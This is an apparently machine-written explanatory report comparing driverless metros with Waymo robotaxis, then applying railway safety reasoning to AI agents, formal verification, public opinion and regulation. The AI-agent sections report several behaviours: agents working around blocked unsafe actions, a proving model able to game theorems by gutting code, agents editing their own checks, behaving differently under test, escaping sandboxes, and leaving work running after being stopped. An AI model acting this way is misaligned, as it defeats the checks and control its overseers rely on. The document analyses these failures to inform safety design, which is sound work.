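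Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires counting crashes the same way for both. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing human crashes per mile with a fleet's crashed vehicles per mile would nearly double the fleet's apparent risk relative to human drivers. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

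It also includes crashes that were another driver's fault. The review by Understanding AI covered 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A car has less control over being hit than over hitting others, and Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 48% fewer injuries than the benchmark, compared with 96% fewer at intersections.

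### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took reports of crashes involving highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They read the descriptions and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This removed many tiny bumps that companies have to report but human drivers usually don't.

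After exclusions, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, a figure based on only two crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven about 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

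In San Francisco, the benchmark for human drivers depends heavily on how it is calculated. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. They used police reports from the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes, whereas Waymo concentrates on the busy streets its cars use. The two benchmarks also cover different periods. Across all cities, the injury crash rates from the two methods differ by more than a factor of two for both Waymo and human drivers, but the reduction is almost the same, at 82% and 81%. That agreement is stronger evidence of a reduction than either result alone.

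The check is not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions. No national rule requires companies to report mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results showed the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and the institute called for better federal monitoring.

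### What the comparison leaves out

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

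This crash would not count in Waymo's comparison, because nothing touched the Waymo. The company leaves out such crashes to match police data, which omit vehicles that were not hit. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours Waymo if its cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do. Understanding AI found that most of Waymo's likely mistakes were of this kind. In Arizona, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving, and stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

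Another objection is that an empty car has nobody in it to injure, and Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. This partly explains the lower injury rate, but not the reduction in crashes that set off airbags, since a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Beating it shows that Waymo's cars improve on the driving people actually do, which is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries they prevent, but not that they drive better than an alert person in a new car. In a study Waymo did with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

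The data include little or no driving in snow, and Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly mileage for human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) cautioned that the cars drive on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argued that the effect on public health could rival that of seat belts, but only if the results hold as the service grows. Teoh and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to new locations or other companies.

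### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its driverless cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes before July 2026. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website that tracks incidents. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was entering a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle, and the rider later died in hospital, according to Understanding AI.

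In the four areas studied by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it leaves out freeways and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. As a rough comparison, human drivers at the 2.2 rate would have had about six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo were exactly as dangerous, it would still have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer.

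Two fatal crashes instead of the expected six is encouraging, but at 6% the result falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. A third crash that these sources missed would raise that figure to 15%. The crash count is also still changing. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) cites police as saying that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

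### Why a robotaxi's own record matters more

Unlike a metro, a robotaxi company can demonstrate that it meets its safety target for serious-injury crashes mainly by driving. The human benchmark is 0.21 such crashes per million miles, which is high enough to measure. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a fleet was no worse than the benchmark, and Waymo drives that far in less than a month. At 25 mph, the benchmark equals about one crash every 190,000 hours, roughly 500 times the rate that SIL 4 allows for dangerous failures of a protection function.

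Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars are safer than the average driver on the streets they serve, but not that they are as safe as an unattended metro, which has a different safety target and is assessed on different evidence.

Waymo's driving record is evidence of how well its learned components handle the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers they have to recognise, whereas the metro record covers written rules applied on tracks where those people are almost never present. Another century of clean metro service would make engineers more confident about train protection but would not change their estimate of how often a camera system overlooks a cyclist at dusk.

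Even direct evidence applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles. At freeway speeds, a missed obstacle or a badly chosen place to stop could do much more harm, and a good record on city streets cannot show how often either would happen on a freeway.

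## What carries over to AI agents that act through software?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions, for example by running programs or using websites. It has no rails or brakes, so most metro equipment has no direct counterpart. The metro engineers' reasoning may carry over better. They could list the situations a train would meet, state exactly what it must never do, and rely on a stopped train being safe.

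An AI agent that pays a company's bills might read emailed invoices, compare them with orders, send payments through the bank and answer suppliers' questions. Engineers could treat parts of this job much like a metro. For instance, they could forbid payments to accounts that aren't on an approved list and prove that the payment software enforces the rule. Other parts, such as judging whether a supplier's odd request is honest, are more like driving in a city.

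### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a widely discussed plan for giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a serious failure and the system may later receive inputs that differ from those in the tests. Their guarantee has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

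| Part | Paris line 14 | Bill-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Track data, braking rates, and the assumption that sensors detect every train | How the bank, suppliers and staff respond to what the agent does |
| Safety specification | No train passes its limit | No payment to an unapproved account, and no harm to anyone the agent deals with |
| Verifier | Atelier B and the engineers who guided its proofs | A proof checker for the payment rule, but nothing comparable for the agent's judgement |

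Line 14 fits this scheme only loosely. The B proof covered the software, and people separately checked the facts about the tunnel and the trains. The later proof for New York's line 7 included a book of assumptions, which was closer to a world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification at all, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Line 14's specification would probably be level 3, hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state. That was enough for a metro because fences, platform doors and controllers handled much of what the rules left out.

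### Situations nobody can list

An agent that can choose among 20 tools at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences of actions, even before counting what it types into each tool. There are about as many ways to place ten trains on a line of 100 blocks, yet one rule covered every arrangement, so the number of possibilities is not the main obstacle. The rule worked because a train in block 4 is equally dangerous to the train behind it no matter how it got there. But the danger of an email asking the agent to use new bank details depends on whether a supplier or a thief sent it, and the words could be identical.

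People and other agents also adapt to what an agent does. If thieves learn that an agent accepts new bank details after a second email, they will send a second email. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting what people will do. For example, engineers could assume that a supplier might send any message, and prove that no message leads to a payment to an unapproved account.

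This would be a strong guarantee about payments, but the same approach would not work for the agent's answers to questions, because hardly any answer is provably harmless if a reader might do anything with it.

### Harms that resist definition

The rule about approved accounts is easy to write because it refers only to things stored in a computer. A rule against harming suppliers is much harder to write. A late payment could bankrupt a small firm, and people may disagree about whether refusing a doubtful invoice harms anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague. Forbidding an agent to do anything it "believes" to be harmful would not solve the problem, because nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

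Engineers could use a simpler measure, such as the number of complaints from suppliers. But an agent that tries to minimise complaints could pay every invoice, including false ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or machines aim for it. An agent that plans better needs a more precise specification, because it can find more ways to satisfy the wording without doing what people wanted.

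### An agent that can change its own controls

Developers retrain AI models far more often than RATP changed line 14's software, and a proof about one version of a model does not apply to the next. Such proofs are also infeasible for large models. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to be useful.

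A proof about the payment software would still hold after the agent is retrained, because it makes no assumption about what the agent decides. Automatic train protection likewise doesn't depend on what a train's driving software decides, and the driving software cannot rewrite it. But an agent that can run programs might be able to edit the list of approved accounts, give itself new permissions or get another program to make the payment. The proof therefore has to assume that the agent cannot alter the checks or the computer they run on.

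An agent can cause this problem without a hostile aim. If its developers trained it to finish tasks, it may treat a blocked payment as an obstacle to get around. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents built on language models. In one study, of agents that used tools to carry out transactions, safeguards blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents then found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they completed fewer than one task in 20 both correctly and safely. Nobody has yet replicated this study, but it describes a kind of failure that metros do not have, since a train held at a platform by a door interlock does not look for another way to leave.

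### Fences around narrow dangers

Proponents can reply that a guarantee against only one danger is still useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* disputes the synthesiser proposal, arguing that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A reader replied to the article that the proposal was only to block certain pathogens. Both had a point, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose only that in one place, but elsewhere describe an AI system that verifies the risk of any given sequence. Engineers could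 probably prove that a synthesiser rejects everything on a list of known pathogens, but the synthesiser could still make a new pathogen.

People can also remove a restriction that made a system safe. *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent if somebody adds a simple loop that prompts it for the next action and carries out the answer.

Guarantees can also be probabilistic. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, and engineers prove that the agent is safe for *n* steps within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the agent should then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in 1,000, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The true probability may be higher, but an agent that works for days could take many thousands of steps.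 Somebody also has to justify the value of *ε*, which is hard when the model includes people.

Dalrymple and colleagues' more general reply to their critics is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The speaker in the talk thought this only moved the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. The book of assumptions for line 7 suggests that moving the problem can help, because railway engineers could check each entry. But those entries were about trains, equipment and procedures. An entry for a software agent, such as "suppliers do not lie about their bank details", would be easy to read but false.

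### When AI writes the proofs

The labor needed to write proofs used to be a strong objection to the plan. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes the leading AI models of late 2025 as a sudden, large improvement in writing formal proofs. As with the scripts that AI writes for Atelier B, people don't have to trust the model, because a separate program checks the proof.

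Donaldson had never used the proof checker Lean, but with AI's help made rapid progress on a sizeable proof in the theory of computation. Checking results in Lean or Rocq, a similar program, is increasingly routine in Donaldson's field. A few years earlier, usually only groups with years of expertise would have tried this.

AI can also write proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic and its partner Theorem did this. Many libraries come with a *fuzz harness*, a short program that feeds them random data to see whether they crash. The project turned each harness into a theorem stating that the program does not crash on any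 input smaller than 64 MB. Claude then wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checked it. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs.

When Claude found a bug, it could change the library and prove the new version correct. This meant it could cheat by rewriting the program to do so little that it couldn't crash. The project therefore penalised, recorded and audited changes to the library. A proof checker cannot detect this kind of cheating, because the theorem about the useless program would be true.

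Making proofs easier to write could also make it easier to keep guarantees up to date. Adding one feature to seL4 once took about a person-year of new proof work. Donaldson cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after software changes. If so, frequent updates would be less of an obstacle to guarantees about the software around an agent, though not to guarantees about the agent's own judgement.

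### Proving the wrong thing

Lim and colleagues constructed an example to show what the proofs about libraries can miss. A program opens a 64-byte file and reads 40 bytes, then tries to read another 40. On the second read, the library should stop after the remaining 24 bytes, but a bug makes it read 16 bytes past the end, into memory that may hold other data. The harness reads from the file only once, so the theorem is true but doesn't cover the second read, where the bug occurs.

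Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that allow every legitimate sequence of requests, and have published them for 29 libraries. Theorems about these harnesses would mean much more but are harder to prove, and the researchers have released them as challenges for others to solve.

Mathematicians have an easier starting point because they can usually state exactly what they want to prove, and a theorem about numbers does not have to match a particular company's computer system. For most software, nobody has written an exact statement of what it should do. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes this lack of specifications as a key bottleneck, because without them verification tools have nothing to check the software against.

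Experiments suggest AI is much better at using specifications than at writing them. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), coding agents tried to fix real software problems. Giving them a correct specification raised the share they solved from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification tool. Asking them to write their own specification first did not help. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

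World models have similar problems. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of software often leave out important behaviour and include states that the real program never reaches. Yet it cites tests in which such models reproduced known bugs in five real systems, so they can already be useful. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes the verification of an operating-system kernel, reports that agents got stuck on some large changes. When asked to track which processor core was running the code, one agent began rewriting every specification and proof without getting closer to finishing.

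These results support the prediction in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that AI would help more with proving than with modelling and specifying. The paper uses the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars to show the gap between verifying software and proving that a whole system will work. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land. In one analysis of Mars missions, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure. The broken wire in Yokohama showed the same gap on a driverless railway.

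Even a correct specification of a program doesn't cover what the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that fed random data to a verified file-compression program. The test exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software the program needed to run.

### What the research programmes are building

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with aims close to those of Dalrymple and colleagues, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs speculative research, funds it. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks its proposed actions.

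In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme no longer planned to develop specialised AI models because general ones had improved so quickly. Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from training models to building tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is now focusing first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

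This narrower aim has a good precedent. In an earlier American military programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Ammann hopes to extend the methods later to power grids, transport and other systems that combine software with physical equipment.

Donaldson is working on Keystone, one of the projects that ARIA funds, which aims to verify the software that runs large language models for many customers at once. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a language model is a mathematical function that calculates the next piece of text from the text so far. A proof could show that the servers calculate this function correctly, but not that the resulting text is true or harmless. Similarly, Line 14's coded processor could check that a calculation was carried out correctly, but not that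 it was the right calculation.

With its new direction, the programme partly concedes the critics' point. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and check. The programme is therefore funding tools for finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task. The programmes are making progress on the software that surrounds agents, which corresponds roughly to train protection, but much less on the agents' own judgement.

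### Is a test environment a fenced track?

Developers often test agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment such as a computer with no internet access and only copies of real data. A metro fence also limits what can happen, but it mainly keeps people away from the train, while a sandbox has to keep the agent away from everything else. Unlike a train, an agent that writes programs may search for a gap and find one, and a more capable agent may find one that earlier agents missed. A sandbox that has contained every agent so far is therefore only weak evidence that it will contain the next model. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments.

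A driverless metro runs behind the same fence in testing and in passenger service. A bill-paying agent has to leave its test sandbox to be useful, because it needs access to a real bank and real email. Its test record therefore comes from different conditions than the ones it works in. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system might detect signs of a test and behave differently, which is not a concern with train control.

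Some agents could be confined to a closed environment. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one that interacts only with a proof checker and can only add proved facts to a library. This is about as close as an agent can get to running on a fenced track. They would also train it only on mathematics and computer science, so that it had little information about the outside world. Claude, which wrote the proofs about open-source libraries, is a general model and lacks the protection of restricted training.

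Engineers could try to prove that a sandbox's software lets nothing out. Such a proof would still depend on the hardware, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

### Stopping an agent

Stopping an agent is usually safe while it is only reading, or while it is changing a copy that nobody uses yet. The bill-paying agent can stop safely before it sends a payment if a short delay does no harm. If the bill is due that day, stopping could make the payment late.

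Stopping an agent is most dangerous between two steps that must both be completed. If somebody stops an agent after it sends £10,000 but before it records the payment, the company's accounts will still show an unpaid bill, and the agent may pay it again after a restart. An agent stopped partway through updating a company's computers might leave half of them unable to communicate with the rest.

Databases avoid some of these problems by grouping changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect either completely or not at all. This works only for changes the database controls, so it cannot take back an email. The company can give each payment a unique reference and have the bank reject duplicates, so that repeating the step does not send the money twice.

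Stopping an agent may not stop its work, because it may have scheduled a program to run overnight or passed part of the task to another agent. Train protection cuts the motors directly instead of relying on the driving software to stop the train. The equivalent for an agent is to withdraw its access to the bank and email, along with the access of anything it has started.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, and call for a trustworthy backup that can bring a system to a safe state. For an agent that pays bills, the backup could be a simple program that finishes or cancels the current payment, records the result and blocks new payments. Engineers could specify this program exactly and prove it correct. For an agent repairing a hospital's computer network, the backup would have to recognise which half-finished repairs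 were dangerous, and that might require almost as much knowledge as the repair itself.

The order to stop can also come too late. Dantas and colleagues found that systems that monitor agents while they work provide guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. Steps that each look harmless may still cause damage together. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This would shorten the sequence that engineers have to verify and let them choose the stopping points in advance, such as after a batch of payments and never in the middle of one.

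## Do people and regulators carry their trust from trains to cars?

Most Londoners would be comfortable on a self-driving train, but most would be uncomfortable in a self-driving car, so at least some people judge the two separately. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether riding driverless trains makes people more willing to accept driverless cars, so that is much less certain. Regulators can borrow the railways' way of judging safety without assuming that cars deserve the same trust as trains. France has done this, Britain has done it in part, and the United States has hardly done it.

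### Opinion on trains and cars

The polling company YouGov surveyed people in eight countries in May and June 2026, and Londoners in July, according to the dates in its *Travel & transport*. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Singapore was the exception, though only 43% were positive, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026).

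Most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology for buses, trains*. Most felt uncomfortable about self-driving cars, but YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that they tended to think such cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers. Many therefore seem to doubt the cars' safety today more than the idea itself.

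The preference for staff matters because London's best-known driverless trains, on the Docklands Light Railway, have staff on board. Riding that line has given Londoners little chance to get used to trains without staff.

An older survey by the law firm Kennedys, *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars*, found less acceptance of autonomous trains, with only 31% of British respondents comfortable with them. It probably dates from about 2019, since it asked what roads would be like by 2039. Kennedys found the result surprising because the Victoria line has used automatic driving since the 1960s. But that line has a driver in every cab, and passengers who don't know that a computer is driving have no reason to trust computers more. Londoners may also be more at ease with automated trains than other Britons, or opinion may have changed since the survey.

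The most detailed poll on robotaxis is *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), from the Greater London Authority, the capital's regional government. YouGov questioned 1,053 London adults between 12 and 19 June. The question described robotaxis as "self-driving cars operated for a ridesharing company" and asked whether people supported or opposed them in principle. Of those polled, 42% were opposed, 29% were in favour, and 29% took neither side or didn't know. For a sample this size, the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points.

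Respondents could choose up to three concerns. The most common was the car's ability to respond to unexpected situations, at 48%, followed by collisions at 41% and technical failure at 39%. Only 28% chose the absence of a human driver. Many Londoners therefore seem to worry that streets are unpredictable, as do the engineers who credit the trains' safety to their tracks.

Jobs ranked sixth among concerns in the London poll, at 25%. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026), however, reported that Britons feared job losses most. People may think more about their own safety when asked about their concerns with using a robotaxi, and more about taxi drivers' jobs when asked about driverless cars in general.

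Wording affects the level of opposition too. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,000 British adults which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal. YouGov's *Do you think that fully driverless cars* (2026) asked 5,168 adults whether British roads should be open to such cars. In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in one. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reported answers to a similar question from 29 countries in 2024.

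| Who and when | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, October 2025 | Which taxi would you choose? | 6% driverless | 85% human driver |
| Britain, January 2026 | Should driverless cars be allowed? | 20% | 62% |
| London, June 2026 | Do you support robotaxis in principle? | 29% | 42% |
| United States, February 2026 | Would you be comfortable riding in one? | Not compared here | 71% |
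| 29 countries, 2024 | Would you be comfortable riding in one? | Not compared here | 57% |

The taxi question produced the most one-sided result, partly because it removed the main reasons for choosing a driverless car. Someone who is happy for others to use robotaxis may still prefer a human driver at the same price. The London poll offered a neutral answer, which probably reduced both the support and the opposition it recorded.

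### Does riding a driverless train change minds?

Trust in driverless metros could plausibly carry over to cars. A daily passenger on Paris line 14 gets used to trains without drivers and learns that they can be dependable. But the passenger also sees the platform doors and may conclude that the train is safe because of them. People who like their metro might also see robotaxis as competition for it. Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* describes roughly this mix of views among 8,418 adults in nine European capitals.

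Comparisons between countries don't clearly show that trust carries over from driverless metros to cars. Singapore has driverless metro lines and the most positive view of driverless cars among the eight countries YouGov surveyed. Japan and South Korea also have such lines, and Bautista and colleagues found people there consistently more comfortable with driverless cars. But people there were also more comfortable with surgery by robots, which riding a metro can hardly explain. A general ease with machines could account for both attitudes, and perhaps also for the decision to build driverless metros. France, Germany, Italy and Spain have driverless lines too, but discomfort with driverless cars prevailed in all four.

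Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, but even that share can mean substantial differences between countries. If 57% of people are uncomfortable and the answers count simply as yes or no, the total variance is 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.245. Six per cent of that is 0.0147, and its square root is 0.12, so a typical country would differ from the average by about 12 percentage points. Differences that large could include a meaningful effect of driverless metros, but they could also reflect wealth, age, road safety or anything else that varies between countries.

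Comparing people within a city makes it hard to separate the effect of riding trains from other differences between them. In the GLA's poll, inner Londoners were more likely than others to support robotaxis and to say they would use them. They probably ride more trains, but private renters and people aged 35 to 49 were also more favourable, and some of these groups overlap.

Metro riders could be much more likely than non-riders to accept driverless cars even if riding had no effect on their views. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the people in a city like new technology. Of these, 60% accept driverless cars and 80% ride the driverless metro. Among the others, 20% accept the cars and 40% ride the metro. Even if riding changes nobody's mind, about 47% of riders accept the cars, compared with 30% of non-riders.

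A better test would be to survey the same people before and after a driverless line opens, and to do the same in a similar city without one. If acceptance of driverless cars rose by eight points in the first city and five in the second, the line's effect would be about three points. A converted line would be especially useful because its existing passengers would not have chosen it for its automation. Passengers on Paris line 1, for example, were already using it when the drivers left. Washington's Red Line would also be suitable if it becomes driverless. Its trains will have workers in the cab until at least 2033, so there is still time to survey passengers beforehand.

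No published study seems to have tested whether experience with driverless trains changes people's view of driverless cars. Clean Cities noted that international polls of city residents were rare and that none before its own had covered both automated vehicles and public transport. Surveys that cover both trains and cars, as YouGov's did, can show which people prefer, but not how experience with trains affected their view of cars.

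Only 5% of American adults have ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center. Most people's opinions of these cars must therefore come from news, advertising, other people's stories or seeing the cars on the street, so a single well-publicised crash could have more influence than millions of uneventful journeys.

### Washington after Fort Totten

Washington's metro had used automatic driving for 33 years when two trains collided near Fort Totten in 2009. The driving equipment was not at fault, but the transit authority turned it off on every line. The authority restored it on the Red Line in 2024 and on the other lines in 2025. Drivers stayed in their cabs, and Fortune compared the restored system to cruise control.

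Turning off automatic driving was a reasonable precaution at first. Automatic driving follows whatever speed the signalling permits, so if another track circuit had failed to detect a train, a driver already working the controls might have braked slightly sooner. That reason became weaker as the authority tested and replaced its circuits, so it does not easily explain a gap of fifteen years.

Statistically, one accident should not cancel a long safety record, since a first failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by only a little more than half. But a crash can reveal a fault that nobody knew to look for. After Fort Totten, engineers could not rule out the same fault elsewhere in the network, and until they had checked, the earlier years without a collision gave little reassurance.

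Osaka had similarly put an attendant on every New Tram train after the 1993 crash. In both cities the automatic equipment could still drive the trains, and the operators added a person who could take over.

The Fort Totten crash in Washington also changed American law. Until 2012, federal law barred the Federal Transit Administration from setting national safety standards for metros. Congress then gave the agency that power and set stronger requirements for the state bodies that oversee metro safety. These changes brought closer supervision to all American metros, including those that had never used automatic driving.

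Waymo's experience somewhat supports David King's view that people forgive private companies more readily than the state. The company has kept operating despite fatal crashes, the San Francisco blackout and a recall, though regulators have restricted where it can drive.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its regulator's trust over a single injury, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The alleged misrepresentation may have mattered as much as the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

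A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that Washington has only one metro operator. When people lost confidence in its automatic trains, no other company could keep running them. In San Francisco, Waymo continued operating after Cruise left. But one company's failure can still affect others. China stopped issuing new robotaxi authorisations after Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan, which affected companies that had no part in the incident.

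Regulators do not simply follow public opinion either. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, published the capital's poll in *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026). The chair of its transport committee called the strength of opposition "concerning" and urged the transport department and Transport for London (TfL) to take it seriously. The following month, TfL granted licences to robotaxi companies, according to AutoSpies.

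### A railway principle in French road law

French regulators assess new metros by the GAME principle (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "at least equivalent overall"). A new guided-transport system must be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. A 2003 decree made this a legal requirement for metros and trams, and the decree that replaced it in 2017 kept the requirement.

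France then applied the same principle to roads. Decree 2021-873, issued in June 2021, covers automated passenger services on routes or in zones defined in advance. Their overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties must be at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of systems performing comparable functions. The wording closely follows the railway rule but adds a reference to reasonably foreseeable traffic conditions on the route.

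The word "overall" lets an operator offset one risk against another. Suppose that human-driven buses on a route injure six people in collisions and four in falls on board for every ten million kilometres. An automated minibus that injures two in collisions and seven in falls over the same distance would have a lower total, nine instead of ten, even though falls injure more passengers. The total could also hide a shift of risk from passengers to pedestrians, depending on how the assessor groups the injuries.

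The choice of comparison matters even more. French law took its method of comparison from the railways, but a minibus in traffic provides a service comparable to that of an ordinary bus, not a metro behind platform doors. Its developer therefore cannot use the safety of Paris line 14 as evidence that the minibus is safe, and doesn't have to match that line's safety either.

This method can also become stricter over time. If automated minibuses prove much safer than buses with drivers, they may become the benchmark for the next system. A standard based only on human drivers would become stricter only if the drivers improved.

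Much of the railway procedure carried over along with the principle. The developer or operator prepares a safety file, and a state-approved independent body (*organisme qualifié agréé*) assesses it. STRMTG, the government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, approves these bodies and publishes guidance for them. The assessment covers the whole service, including the vehicle, route, maintenance and remote staff. A substantial change requires a new assessment.

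The requirement for state authorisation did not carry over from metros to automated road services. The prefect, who represents the state locally, has to authorise a metro before it opens. The organisation responsible for an automated road service decides when it may start, after an independent assessor has given its opinion. The road procedure therefore relies more on the assessor's competence and independence.

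### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without those vehicles. The quoted phrase comes from ordinary driving law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

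This standard is higher than average driving, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers in American cities does not test it directly. But a large enough improvement on the average would probably meet it. For example, if careful and competent drivers had 70% fewer injury crashes than average, a fleet with 82% fewer would do better than them. The 70% is only an illustration, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover.

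Regulators can define such a driver for a particular situation instead. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, includes a model of how a competent and careful driver reacts when another car cuts into the lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. Engineers can then use simulation to check whether an automated car avoids every collision that this driver would avoid. They cannot easily write a similar model for judging whether a man standing beside the road is about to cross.

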